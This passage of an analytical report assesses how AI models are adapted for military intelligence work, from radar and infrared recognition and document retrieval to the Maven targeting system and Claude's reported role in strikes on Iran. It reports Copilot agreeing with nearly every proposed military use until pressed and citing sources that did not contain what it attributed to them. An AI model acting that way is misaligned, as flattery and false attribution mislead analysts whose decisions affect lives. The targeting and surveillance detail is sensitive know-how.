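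Wu and colleagues say they kept test images out of their training data. But their data includes ATRNet-STAR's training set, the source of the overlap in Inkawhich's study, so their scores may benefit in the same way. Their model scored 11 points higher than Inkawhich's best model on unseen sides and less than one point higher on new backgrounds.

The model's accuracy fell further when the terrain changed than when the viewing angle did. When the labelled images covered one 60-degree sector around each vehicle, accuracy was 82% and 88% in the two neighbouring sectors and between 71% and 76% farther round. When the labelled images came from a desert, accuracy was about 49% at a factory and in a city, and 35% in woodland. Crews often hide vehicles among trees, so a military user would particularly want the model to work in woodland.

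### Answering questions about radar images

The models in these tests output a label. An analyst might prefer to ask a question in words, which requires a vision-language model. Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned one, LLaVA-NeXT, on 3,112 MSTAR images of ten types of vehicle and one test object made of simple shapes. They estimate that training every parameter would have cost more than $800 in rented computing for each model. They needed only one ordinary GPU because they used a form of LoRA that also compresses the model.

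The best version identified the correct vehicle type in 98% of 2,778 test images. The test was easy because, for each type, the training and test images show the same individual vehicle at angles that differ in steepness by only two degrees. On a similar MSTAR test, Inkawhich's web model with LoRA reached 99%.

Ramirez and colleagues suspect that their model partly relied on traces of where the images were collected or how the files were converted, and used them to narrow down the answer. Most of its errors involved the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, two armoured vehicles whose images came from a different site than most of the others and had been converted with different software. This shortcut would work in the test but fail on new images. One version of the model also named vehicles that do not exist, such as the "D-72".

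In a second experiment, the team trained the model to write a short caption that named the vehicle and described it, for example as tracked or amphibious. About 98% of the captions were correct. But when the team asked, "Is this vehicle wheeled or tracked?", the model almost always replied with one of the captions it had learned. Each vehicle type had only one caption, so the training had rewarded the model for producing one of 11 fixed sentences, whatever the question. Training it on varied questions and answers might prevent this, but someone has to write and check them.

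Recent commercial models can answer questions about radar images without special training, though not reliably. In *XLSAR-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology tested models on 405 whole radar scenes averaging about 51 million pixels each. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol correctly answered 63% of 14,250 multiple-choice questions in English, and GLM-5.3-flash, a Chinese model, correctly answered 67%. About half of the questions asked what a given object was, and both models did best on these. When counting objects across a whole scene, GPT-6.1-sol was right 36% of the time, compared with 70% for human experts.

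Finding objects was much harder than answering questions, as it was in satellite photographs. GPT-6.1-sol drew an acceptable box around a described target about 10% of the time. GLM-5.3-flash, which was better at answering questions, did so 0.2% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also used LoRA to adapt Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. Its accuracy on the questions rose from 34% to 75%, but it still could not locate targets. Shrinking the scenes had probably erased many small targets, so some of the model's new accuracy may come from learning which answers are likely, such as that objects in a harbour are usually ships. Asking the questions again without the images, as Fu and colleagues did in their test on satellite photographs, would show how much of the accuracy comes from this.

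### Infrared

Infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off. People and trucks keep their familiar outlines, which gives web-trained models more recognisable cues than radar does, but the models tend to miss the heat itself. *T-CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, can recognise objects by their contours but is often insensitive to their heat. *ThermEval* (2026) also finds systematic errors in vision-language models trained mostly on ordinary photographs. Models that could not read the colour scale beside a thermal image did consistently worse on questions about temperature.

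A correct answer can hide faulty reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) describes models that picked the right option but justified it by an object's shape or by reflections from headlights. This would matter to a military user when a decoy has the outline of a vehicle but no warm engine.

Fine detail is difficult too. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026), a civilian robotics study, tested seven models that can run on local machines. The models recognised broad types of activity but struggled to tell coughing, sneezing and yawning apart. Simple image processing and extra reasoning helped only some models, and only slightly.

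More training would be the obvious remedy, but suitable data is scarce. According to *T-CLIP*, no large collection of thermal images has useful captions. One collection gives every image the same caption, "An infrared thermal image".

### Data or computing

For radar, computing is a smaller obstacle than data. Wu and colleagues trained their model on four high-end GPUs, and Li and colleagues used eight for a model trained on about 320,000 images. A defence ministry can afford either. Inkawhich concludes that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled", and the results support this. The 68,000 images from ATRNet-STAR raised the off-the-shelf average by 18 points, while billions of extra parameters had raised it by about five.

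Little radar data is public because much of it is sensitive, and labelling it takes experts. Chen and colleagues rated 116 models that people use or could use for radar. They found that vision-language models built specifically for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite imagery, which they blame mainly on the shortage of large, public, labelled collections. They took the results from each model's own publication and did not rerun the tests, so the comparison is rough. The shortage of data also makes test scores less trustworthy, because developers often train on the same few collections that the tests come from.

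The number of images is a poor guide to their variety. Wu and colleagues used about twice as many images as Inkawhich and made almost no progress on new backgrounds. Nearly a third of their images, 116,598, came from MSTAR. Li and colleagues count only 12,092 images in their copy of that collection, so the larger figure probably includes many versions of the same pictures. The models seem to lack images of the same vehicle in many different places.

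Better training methods can get more out of existing data. A common exercise, which *SAMBA* (2026) describes as mainstream for radar, hides parts of an image and has the model fill them in. Because radar images contain speckle, this partly rewards the model for reproducing random noise. Even a model that predicts the true strength *s* perfectly has an average squared error of *s*²/*L*. Li and colleagues instead had their model predict edges and other structure that speckle barely changes. With the same images and type of model, this raised accuracy at recognising MSTAR vehicles from a single labelled example of each from 72% to 93%. On one ship-detection test, their model came within 0.2 points of a model derived from one trained on 400 million satellite images, although scores on that test were already close to the maximum.

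Simulated images are another way to deal with the shortage. In one of Inkawhich's tasks, all the labelled images were simulated and all the test images were real. The model trained on 110,000 radar images, none of them from MSTAR, got 72% right after full fine-tuning. SARATR-X got 89%, but its training collection included unlabelled MSTAR images of the same vehicle types.

An armed force may have much more radar imagery than university researchers do, and if analysts have already labelled enough of it, the force could quickly adapt a web model to common vehicles. ATRNet-STAR used cars and tractors that researchers could place wherever they liked and fly around. But a force that wants to recognise a rare foreign launcher in woodland has to wait until its radar images one there and another source confirms what it was.

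## Working with documents, intercepts and reports

Language models learn mainly from text, so a general model needs less adaptation for an analyst's documents than for radar images. It still lacks the contents of classified files and some military vocabulary, and its training data may include few examples of dialects that people speak but rarely write. Retrieval can supply the files and definitions for much of the vocabulary. Dialects are harder, and at least one intelligence service has trained its own model to handle them.

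### Searching a body of documents

An analyst who searches files wants up-to-date answers with their sources, and fine-tuning is poorly suited to providing either. A model that answers from its training cannot reliably cite the page behind an answer, and it needs retraining whenever a manual changes. It may also reveal part of a secret report to a user not cleared to read it. Retrieval avoids these problems if the software checks each user's access. Even FitzGerald and colleagues, who fine-tuned EdgeRunner 20B on military documents, put the model in a product that retrieves passages and links its answers to them.

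Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), at a research institute in São José dos Campos, built a retrieval system for the Brazilian Air Force that works offline. Software cuts manuals into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and converts each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A small vision-language model describes the diagrams in words so that a text search can find them. When an analyst asks a question, the software picks the 20 pieces whose numbers best match the question. A slower model then compares each piece with the question, and at most five go to the language model that writes the answer.

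The team did not fine-tune any models. If a user marks an answer as poor and leaves a comment, the software adds the comment as a rule to later instructions. When one reviewer asked for numbered lists, the system began using them within two turns.

Dantas and colleagues gave the system a ten-question multiple-choice test about the Air Force's manual for identifying radars, antennas and command posts. Four image analysts took the same test with the manual open. The system ran on a computer with a laptop graphics processor, using three open-weight models in turn. Each model answered every question twice, once with just a letter and once with a justification of two to four lines.

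| Who answered | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26.0 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42.0 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23.0 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

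The system scored 8, while the four analysts averaged 9.5. Three analysts got everything right, and the fourth scored 8, which the paper's abstract gives as the human score. The abstract also compares the system's time of 7.1 minutes with a human average of 26.5, but the system took 7.1 minutes only when it answered without justifications. Dantas and colleagues consider justifications essential for checking the system's work. With them, the system took longer than the analyst who scored 8, although the analysts do not seem to have had to write justifications.

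With only ten questions, a score of 8 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. The questions covered the basics of electromagnetic waves and antennas, which a general model may know without any manual. The team did not publish a run without retrieval, so it is unclear how much retrieval helped. The pilot does show that a small general model with retrieval can run offline on modest hardware and answer most questions of this kind.

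### Translating text and intercepted speech

For newspapers, broadcasts and official statements in a widely written language, asking a general model to translate is often enough, because these models were trained on a lot of similar text. Commercial services also cover many languages. Johansson and Riihonen count about 140 languages and variants in Microsoft's text-analysis service, though not every feature works in all of them.

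Intercepted calls are harder to process than written documents because software has to turn the sound into text first, and the speakers use dialect, slang and half-finished sentences. Retrieval is little help if the model cannot interpret the retrieved passages.

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200 began training its own language model after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture that existing models could process the standard Arabic of literature and the media but not spoken dialects. OpenAI had also turned down the unit's request to install its model on an offline system. Three Israeli security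 sources confirmed that the project existed.

According to one source, the training text came to 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. That is roughly a thousand times as much text as Park and colleagues used for continued pretraining. The unit needed its own recordings because transcripts of everyday spoken Arabic hardly exist online. Even calls with no intelligence value were useful, such as one in which somebody says they are waiting outside a school. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit also trained the model on military terms used by armed groups.

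The project made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023, when language-model specialists from technology companies joined the unit as reservists. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it. Adapting a model to a spoken dialect therefore took well over a year, even for a service that had the recordings and could call up experts. Sayedoff was describing the models available when the project started, and newer commercial models may handle dialect better.

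Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. +972 Magazine reports that commanders in the West Bank can now read raw intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres, and can choose people to arrest from growing lists of suspects. Intelligence sources said these models, together with large-scale surveillance, had significantly increased arrests. Bypassing the linguists saves time but removes the people most likely to notice a mistranslation.

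The same investigation gives no error rates for any of these models. The Israeli army told the reporters that professionals oversee its use of such tools through a rigorous process that ensures maximum accuracy. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit had used highly personal information about people not suspected of any crime, and warned that the model's guesses could incriminate someone.

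### Summarising and drafting

A model needs little knowledge beyond what is on the page to summarise a document, so clear instructions are usually enough. In another of their informal trials, Johansson and Riihonen gave Copilot a public transcript of a drone operation. Copilot, with no military fine-tuning, condensed thousands of lines of dialogue into a coherent incident report. In their other summaries, it could change the length and format several times without losing the main points.

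A well-written summary can still omit the most important line in a document. Finding the omission requires rereading the original, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. Newer models do not always omit less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test with questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. The test did not cover intelligence reports, but a force that replaces its model should check whether the new one omits more.

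Running a general model continuously is affordable. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that a model reading 10,000 tokens every minute would cost $14,454 a year. Their company sells models that run on the customer's own machines, so it has no incentive to understate the cost of cloud models. Using a model to monitor radio traffic or social media would cost much less than employing round-the-clock staff.

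A model that drafts reports must also follow house style. Instructions and a sample report can convey much of that style, but some suppliers fine-tune their models. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama*, the training data included military doctrine and international humanitarian law, and the model follows the writing style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that military and national security officials were trying the model on several classified networks for combat planning and intelligence operations.

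These descriptions come from the company, and officials' willingness to try the model does not show that it writes better reports than Llama 3 with good instructions. Fine-tuning for style makes most sense when a unit writes thousands of reports in one format and has to use a small model that often fails to follow instructions.

### What military fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on military text may help more with vocabulary. US Army logisticians sort supplies into numbered classes, and Ruiz and Sell asked two models how a brigade would keep receiving Class III and Class V supplies as it advanced. Zephyr, a general-purpose model, treated the classes as consumables and repair parts. TRACLM, the Army's fine-tuned model, correctly treated them as fuel and ammunition. Both models had the same 7-billion-parameter base. A commander would notice Zephyr's mistake but might miss errors in less familiar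 terms.

Ruiz and Sell collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. For the first version of their language model, TRACLM, they only continued pretraining a base model on this text. The second version was also trained on 52,000 general questions and answers but struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, they used a larger model to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, and added about 300,000 general ones. Scores on questions from officers' courses rose from 31% to 58% and then to 70%. Each version also used a newer base model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the Army data alone.

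The third version of TRACLM scored nine points higher on these questions than Mistral 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same base. This is the best evidence that the Army data helped, but TRACLM led by just as much on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Its lead on the Army questions may therefore come as much from more and better training in answering questions as from the Army content.

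TRACLM beat the same general-purpose model by 10.5 points at judging whether one sentence from an Army text follows another. Some of those sentences may have been in TRACLM's training data, because the test and the training data both draw on Army doctrine.

FitzGerald and colleagues published even less evidence of what military data adds. They compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on military questions but compared it with its own base model only on general tests, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning improved its military answers. Fine-tuning did little damage to general performance, with a significant loss in just one of 18 comparisons. The model's vendor produced these results itself and used another language model to grade the military answers.

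Their failed runs show how easily fine-tuning can go wrong. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. On the largest military test, one version made 13% more errors than the final model at the original learning rate and 128% more at ten times that rate. Adding machine-written reasoning to the training examples also made the results worse. A team without a good test of its own might not notice such damage before analysts started using the model.

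Park and colleagues' comparison remains more informative because it included an off-the-shelf model with and without retrieval. Retrieval alone produced roughly half the improvement of full training. A unit whose analysts can look up unfamiliar terms may get most of what it needs from retrieval over a good glossary.

### Weighing conflicting reports

Suppose a source reports a brigade in a town, an intercept places it 50 kilometres away, and yesterday's satellite images show empty barracks. An analyst has to ask how old each report is, who could have known where the brigade was, and whether someone wants to mislead. A general model can lay out the contradictions if it is given all three reports and clear instructions. It is much less clear that anyone should rely on it to judge which report is right.

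Retrieval can leave out reports that conflict with the ones it selects. Dantas and colleagues' system passes the model at most five passages, chosen by how well they match the question. If five reports repeat the same rumour in similar words, they may crowd out a report that contradicts it. The passages would then look like agreement between five sources, although all five may go back to one person. A system for this kind of work needs to search separately for contrary evidence and record where each report originated.

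The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Johansson and Riihonen found that Copilot's answers supported nearly every military use they proposed for language models, and described some as unrealistic only after they had pressed the point several times. The trial used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, but an analyst who asks whether the reports support a favoured theory still has reason to ask whether they contradict it as well.

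Fine-tuning a model to weigh evidence would require many past cases, each with all its conflicting reports and a confirmed outcome. Such cases are scarce for the same reason that the reliability of intelligence is hard to measure. Questions written from manuals are plentiful, but nearly all have a single answer that someone can look up.

High scores on tests of military rules are easy to misread. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. Average scores, listed for 20 of the models, ranged from 81.1% to 95.4% without examples, retrieval or fine-tuning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest. The models rarely declined to answer, so refusals explain little of the difference between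 their scores.

Those scores are some evidence of how well models know the rules, but little evidence of how well they can do analysis. In one sample question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and intelligence estimates the military advantage as significant. The model only has to recognise which rule applies. An intelligence staff would have to work out how many civilians are in the building and what the target is worth, often from conflicting sources. Johns and colleagues also had several people review some of the questions and removed those the reviewers disagreed on. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out much of the ambiguity that makes analysis hard.

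The test may also be too easy. Each question has three options, so guessing gets a third right. In all three of the sample questions in the paper, the correct option is the longest, and a model could exploit that pattern if it holds throughout. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the study, scored 89.6%, while the much newer Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 82.4%. This ordering makes the test a poor guide to choosing a model to help analysts.

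Johns and colleagues found that models were more reliable at identifying facts stated in a scenario than at resolving ambiguity or weighing competing values. They caution that their test does not cover deception or uncertain sensor data, both routine in intelligence work.

### Unsupported answers

The main technical limit on all these tasks is hallucination, where a model states something its sources do not support, in the same confident tone as everything else. A mistranslated word or an invented detail in a summary may come from the same tendency, but hallucination is easiest to measure with factual questions.

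The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models with factual questions on a wide range of topics and lets them say that they don't know. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026, the company put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

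A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. If *a* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *h* is its hallucination rate, it answers (1 − *a*)*h* of them wrongly. The share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − *a*)*h* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

The next table applies this to three models. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is estimated from its overall score, which appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

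| Model | Correct, % of questions | Wrong, % | No answer, % | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | about 21% |

Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's accuracy should be at least that of Claude Opus 5.5, which would mean that at most about 24% of Astra's answers were wrong. Astra answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but it is far more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Argon left half the questions unanswered. An analyst who can look elsewhere may well prefer an unanswered question, which prompts another search, to a false answer that may end up in a report.

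These rates depend on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave a model a rate of 15% in September, and the same model scored 4% in October, after the company had updated its questions. The models also had to answer from memory. They should make fewer errors with retrieval, which often gives them the right passage.

Guessing still matters when a search finds nothing useful, which is common in intelligence because many questions have no answer in the files. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions and the files can answer 60. If the models' guessing rates carried over to the other 40, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 unsupported answers and Gemini 4 Argon about two. The rates may not carry over exactly, but a force can easily test its own system by asking questions that it knows the files cannot answer.

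Fine-tuning on generated questions could make a model guess more, because every question has an answer and the training data therefore contains few examples of declining to answer. FitzGerald and colleagues found no significant change on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test does not measure whether EdgeRunner 20B declines military questions it can't answer.

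Citations help only if someone checks the sources. Johansson and Riihonen found that Copilot, which was searching the web as it answered, cited sources that did not contain what it attributed to them. When they pointed this out, its answers got worse, and it suggested that they do their own research. Dantas and colleagues plan to add software that compares each answer with the retrieved passages before an analyst sees it. This could catch claims that the passages do not support, but not errors in the passages themselves.

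### Testing analysts who use a model

The most important test of a model is whether analysts do better work with it than without it. The Brazilian pilot did not test this, because none of the four analysts used the system. Instead, they wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and then rated the work on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings were 6.0 for mental demand and 5.0 for effort. These ratings show only that the task is hard, though Dantas and colleagues see them as strong support for an assistant.

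In the planned next stage, the same analysts will repeat the task with the system's help. Since everyone will have done it by hand first, any improvement could come from practice. Having half of a new group start with the system would help separate its effect from that of practice. The planned measures are questionnaires about workload, ease of use, trust and willingness to adopt the system. A useful trial would also score the reports against known answers and plant errors in the model's output to see how many the analysts catch.

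Such a trial needs many more than four people. If the model raised the share of correct reports from 70% to 80%, a study with one report per analyst would need about 300 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each analyst write several reports, some with the model and some without, would greatly reduce that number. A single air force would still have difficulty finding enough people because, according to Dantas and colleagues, the pool of analysts qualified for this work is extremely limited.

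## Supporting the choice of targets

Staff who choose targets combine imagery, intercepts and written reports. They need to know what an object is, whether it is still there, what is near it, and whether a strike would be lawful and worthwhile. The US military now does much of this work in the Maven Smart System. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system included a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude. Most published figures about Maven concern speed, and very few show how often it is wrong.

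### How detections become a list of targets

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system partly from unpublished Palantir documents. Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts consulted several separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

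Image detectors search the video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the object on the map, see what other sources show about the place, and compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software also suggests a ranking of these options. The same system carries the request up the chain of command and later stores the damage assessment.

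*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes Army exercises in which staff still have to identify and locate a detected object, decide whether it is a lawful and valid target, rank it against others and assign it to a unit that can fire.

People review the output at least twice, when analysts check the detectors' labels and when a commander approves the strike. They do less in between than they used to. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Project Maven came out in 2026, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision process where a person was involved. Computers were taking over three of them, and at a fourth the person had become a supervisor. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, before the military used Claude in Maven, so people may do even less now. US policy calls for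 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not guarantee that a person takes part in every step.

### What the language model added

Maven's specialised detectors took years to become useful. The first ones reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. They assessed each video frame separately, so their boxes flickered on and off. They also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust how the detections appeared on screen. A detector eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had noticed, but Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained poor for years afterwards.

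When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the detectors were not suited to snow or tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes American staff gathering more satellite images and calling on technology companies to retrain the models overnight. A force with fresh images, labels and developers on call can therefore adapt a detector very quickly, although retraining it overnight leaves little time to measure its errors.

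Language models can work with what the detectors have already found. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. According to CSIS, Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build their own assistants. In one of Palantir's examples, users can use ordinary language to ask about another company's detections.

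This division of labour helps explain how a general model could be adopted so quickly. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the model was in use in a war 15 months later. Claude did not have to learn to recognise launchers in overhead images, because other models already did that and Palantir's software had organised the results. But a language model that receives only a written record of a detection also inherits any mistakes in that record. If a detector has labelled a lorry as a launcher, the language model may build a plausible pattern around it without processing the image.

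### Claude in the Iran campaign

Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the model after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Two sources confirmed the military's use of Claude to CBS News (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*), but the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was being used.

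"Target identification" could mean anything from recognising an object in an image to matching a written report with a building on a map. Manson told Bateman that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The News, cited three people who said that Maven was helping with real-time targeting and with ranking targets. They were describing the whole system, which had Claude embedded in it. Claude most likely helped staff search, connect and summarise information about possible targets. No public account shows that it picked a target by itself, or how much its answers affected the ranking.

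By spring 2026, Maven had spread beyond Central Command to every US combatant command and some NATO allies. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved to replace Claude within Maven.

### Users, targets and staff

The published numbers come from people with different interests and levels of access, and several of them measure different things.

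| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven users, May 2025 | more than 20,000 | press reports, according to CSIS |
| Maven users, 2026 | about 80,000 | CSIS, extrapolating from a Palantir claim |
| Targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | Central Command |
| Targets struck in Iran by 9 April 2026 | more than 13,000 | Central Command |
| Targets Maven could process per day before language models | about 1,000 | Manson |
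| The same with language models | about 5,000 | Manson |
| Staff in an Army targeting cell using Maven | about 20 | Probasco |
| Staff in the 2003 Iraq war cell whose performance it matched | more than 2,000 | Probasco |

The estimate of 80,000 users assumes that the number doubled twice in a year, as Palantir says it had been doing. Manson's book, excerpted in March 2026, gives a figure of close to 25,000 US personnel. The two figures may cover different groups, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger one cautiously. Neither figure shows how often people use the system or what they use it for.

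GZERO Media (2026) attributes the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day to Manson. CSIS traces a fivefold gain in targeting speed to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, so both figures probably come from the same person. It is also unclear what "processing" a target includes. Checking a detector's label takes much less work than confirming that a building is still in military use.

The campaign figures, which Vision of Humanity also attributes to Central Command, suggest that producing targets was not the main limit for long. After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 300 targets a day until 9 April, far below 5,000. Some of the difference must be candidates that staff rejected, and aircraft and munitions are also limited. Staff can also choose fixed targets well before a planned attack, so the first day's total is a poor measure of how quickly they chose them.

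*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

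The comparison of 20 staff with 2,000 comes closest of these figures to measuring hours saved. It comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that helped develop Maven, and is based on exercises rather than combat. It measures the cell's efficiency, not the share of its targets that were correct. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this with one person handling each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

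### Speed against accuracy

In tests Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven was trained largely on images from deserts and did worse in other surroundings. Soldiers also told Probasco about a detector that got worse when the weather changed and that developers then improved.

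These results concern image detectors from before the military used Claude in Maven, so they don't show how accurate Claude's summaries or suggestions were. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions without making judgements worse, but gives no error rate for either claim. Central Command's figures from Iran count targets struck, not correct identifications. A single accuracy percentage would also be incomplete without the rate of false alarms, because false alarms can outnumber real finds when targets are rare.

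The 2024 figures can still illustrate how faster work makes review harder. A senior targeting officer estimated for Bloomberg that one person could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Suppose that 84% of the candidates are correct without Maven and 60% with it. An officer who accepted every candidate would approve about 25 correct targets and 5 wrong ones an hour without Maven, and 48 correct and 32 wrong ones with it.

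More generally, if *N* candidates an hour reach a reviewer, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

With 45 seconds per candidate, the officer would have to catch about 85% of the errors with Maven to bring them back down to 5 an hour. The real number of errors is probably lower, because Maven has improved and several people may look at a target. But if a force doubles the number of candidates and the detector's error rate stays the same, its reviewers have to halve the share of errors they miss to keep the number of missed errors constant.

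### Civilian deaths

Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, so a correct detection can still lead to the wrong people being hit. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

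Airwars also has figures from Somalia for the two years before and after Maven's arrival, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays from Shabibi's article in The Intercept. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

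The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The Trump administration had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures can't show that Maven caused more deaths, but Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced them. The figures also date from before Maven used language models.

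On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for the strike on the school at Minab. American forces used Maven in that day's bombardment, but this does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. No published finding shows that Claude identified or ranked the school, or that either system failed to show a warning. Outdated intelligence can cause such a strike without any AI, and software can also pass on an old record before anyone checks it. It is not publicly known which of these happened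 at Minab, if either.

### The case for keeping commercial models out

Before the Iran war, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that commercial foundation models may need to be kept apart from military AI systems. Whittaker, now at the messaging organisation Signal, had earlier joined the protests at Google against Project Maven.

Companies were already offering foundation models for intelligence and targeting while policymakers concentrated on whether such models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One contractor, Primer, advertised software that wrote targeting reports from public sources, which often contain errors and deliberate deception. The reported use of Claude in Iran makes the military use of commercial models much harder to dispute than it was in 2024.

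Commercial models learn from personal data about civilians that developers scrape from the web or buy from brokers. The same data can help an armed force find and follow people. Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model's answers alone, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that no existing method reliably prevents this. An enemy could therefore use a commercial model against the people whose data it contains.

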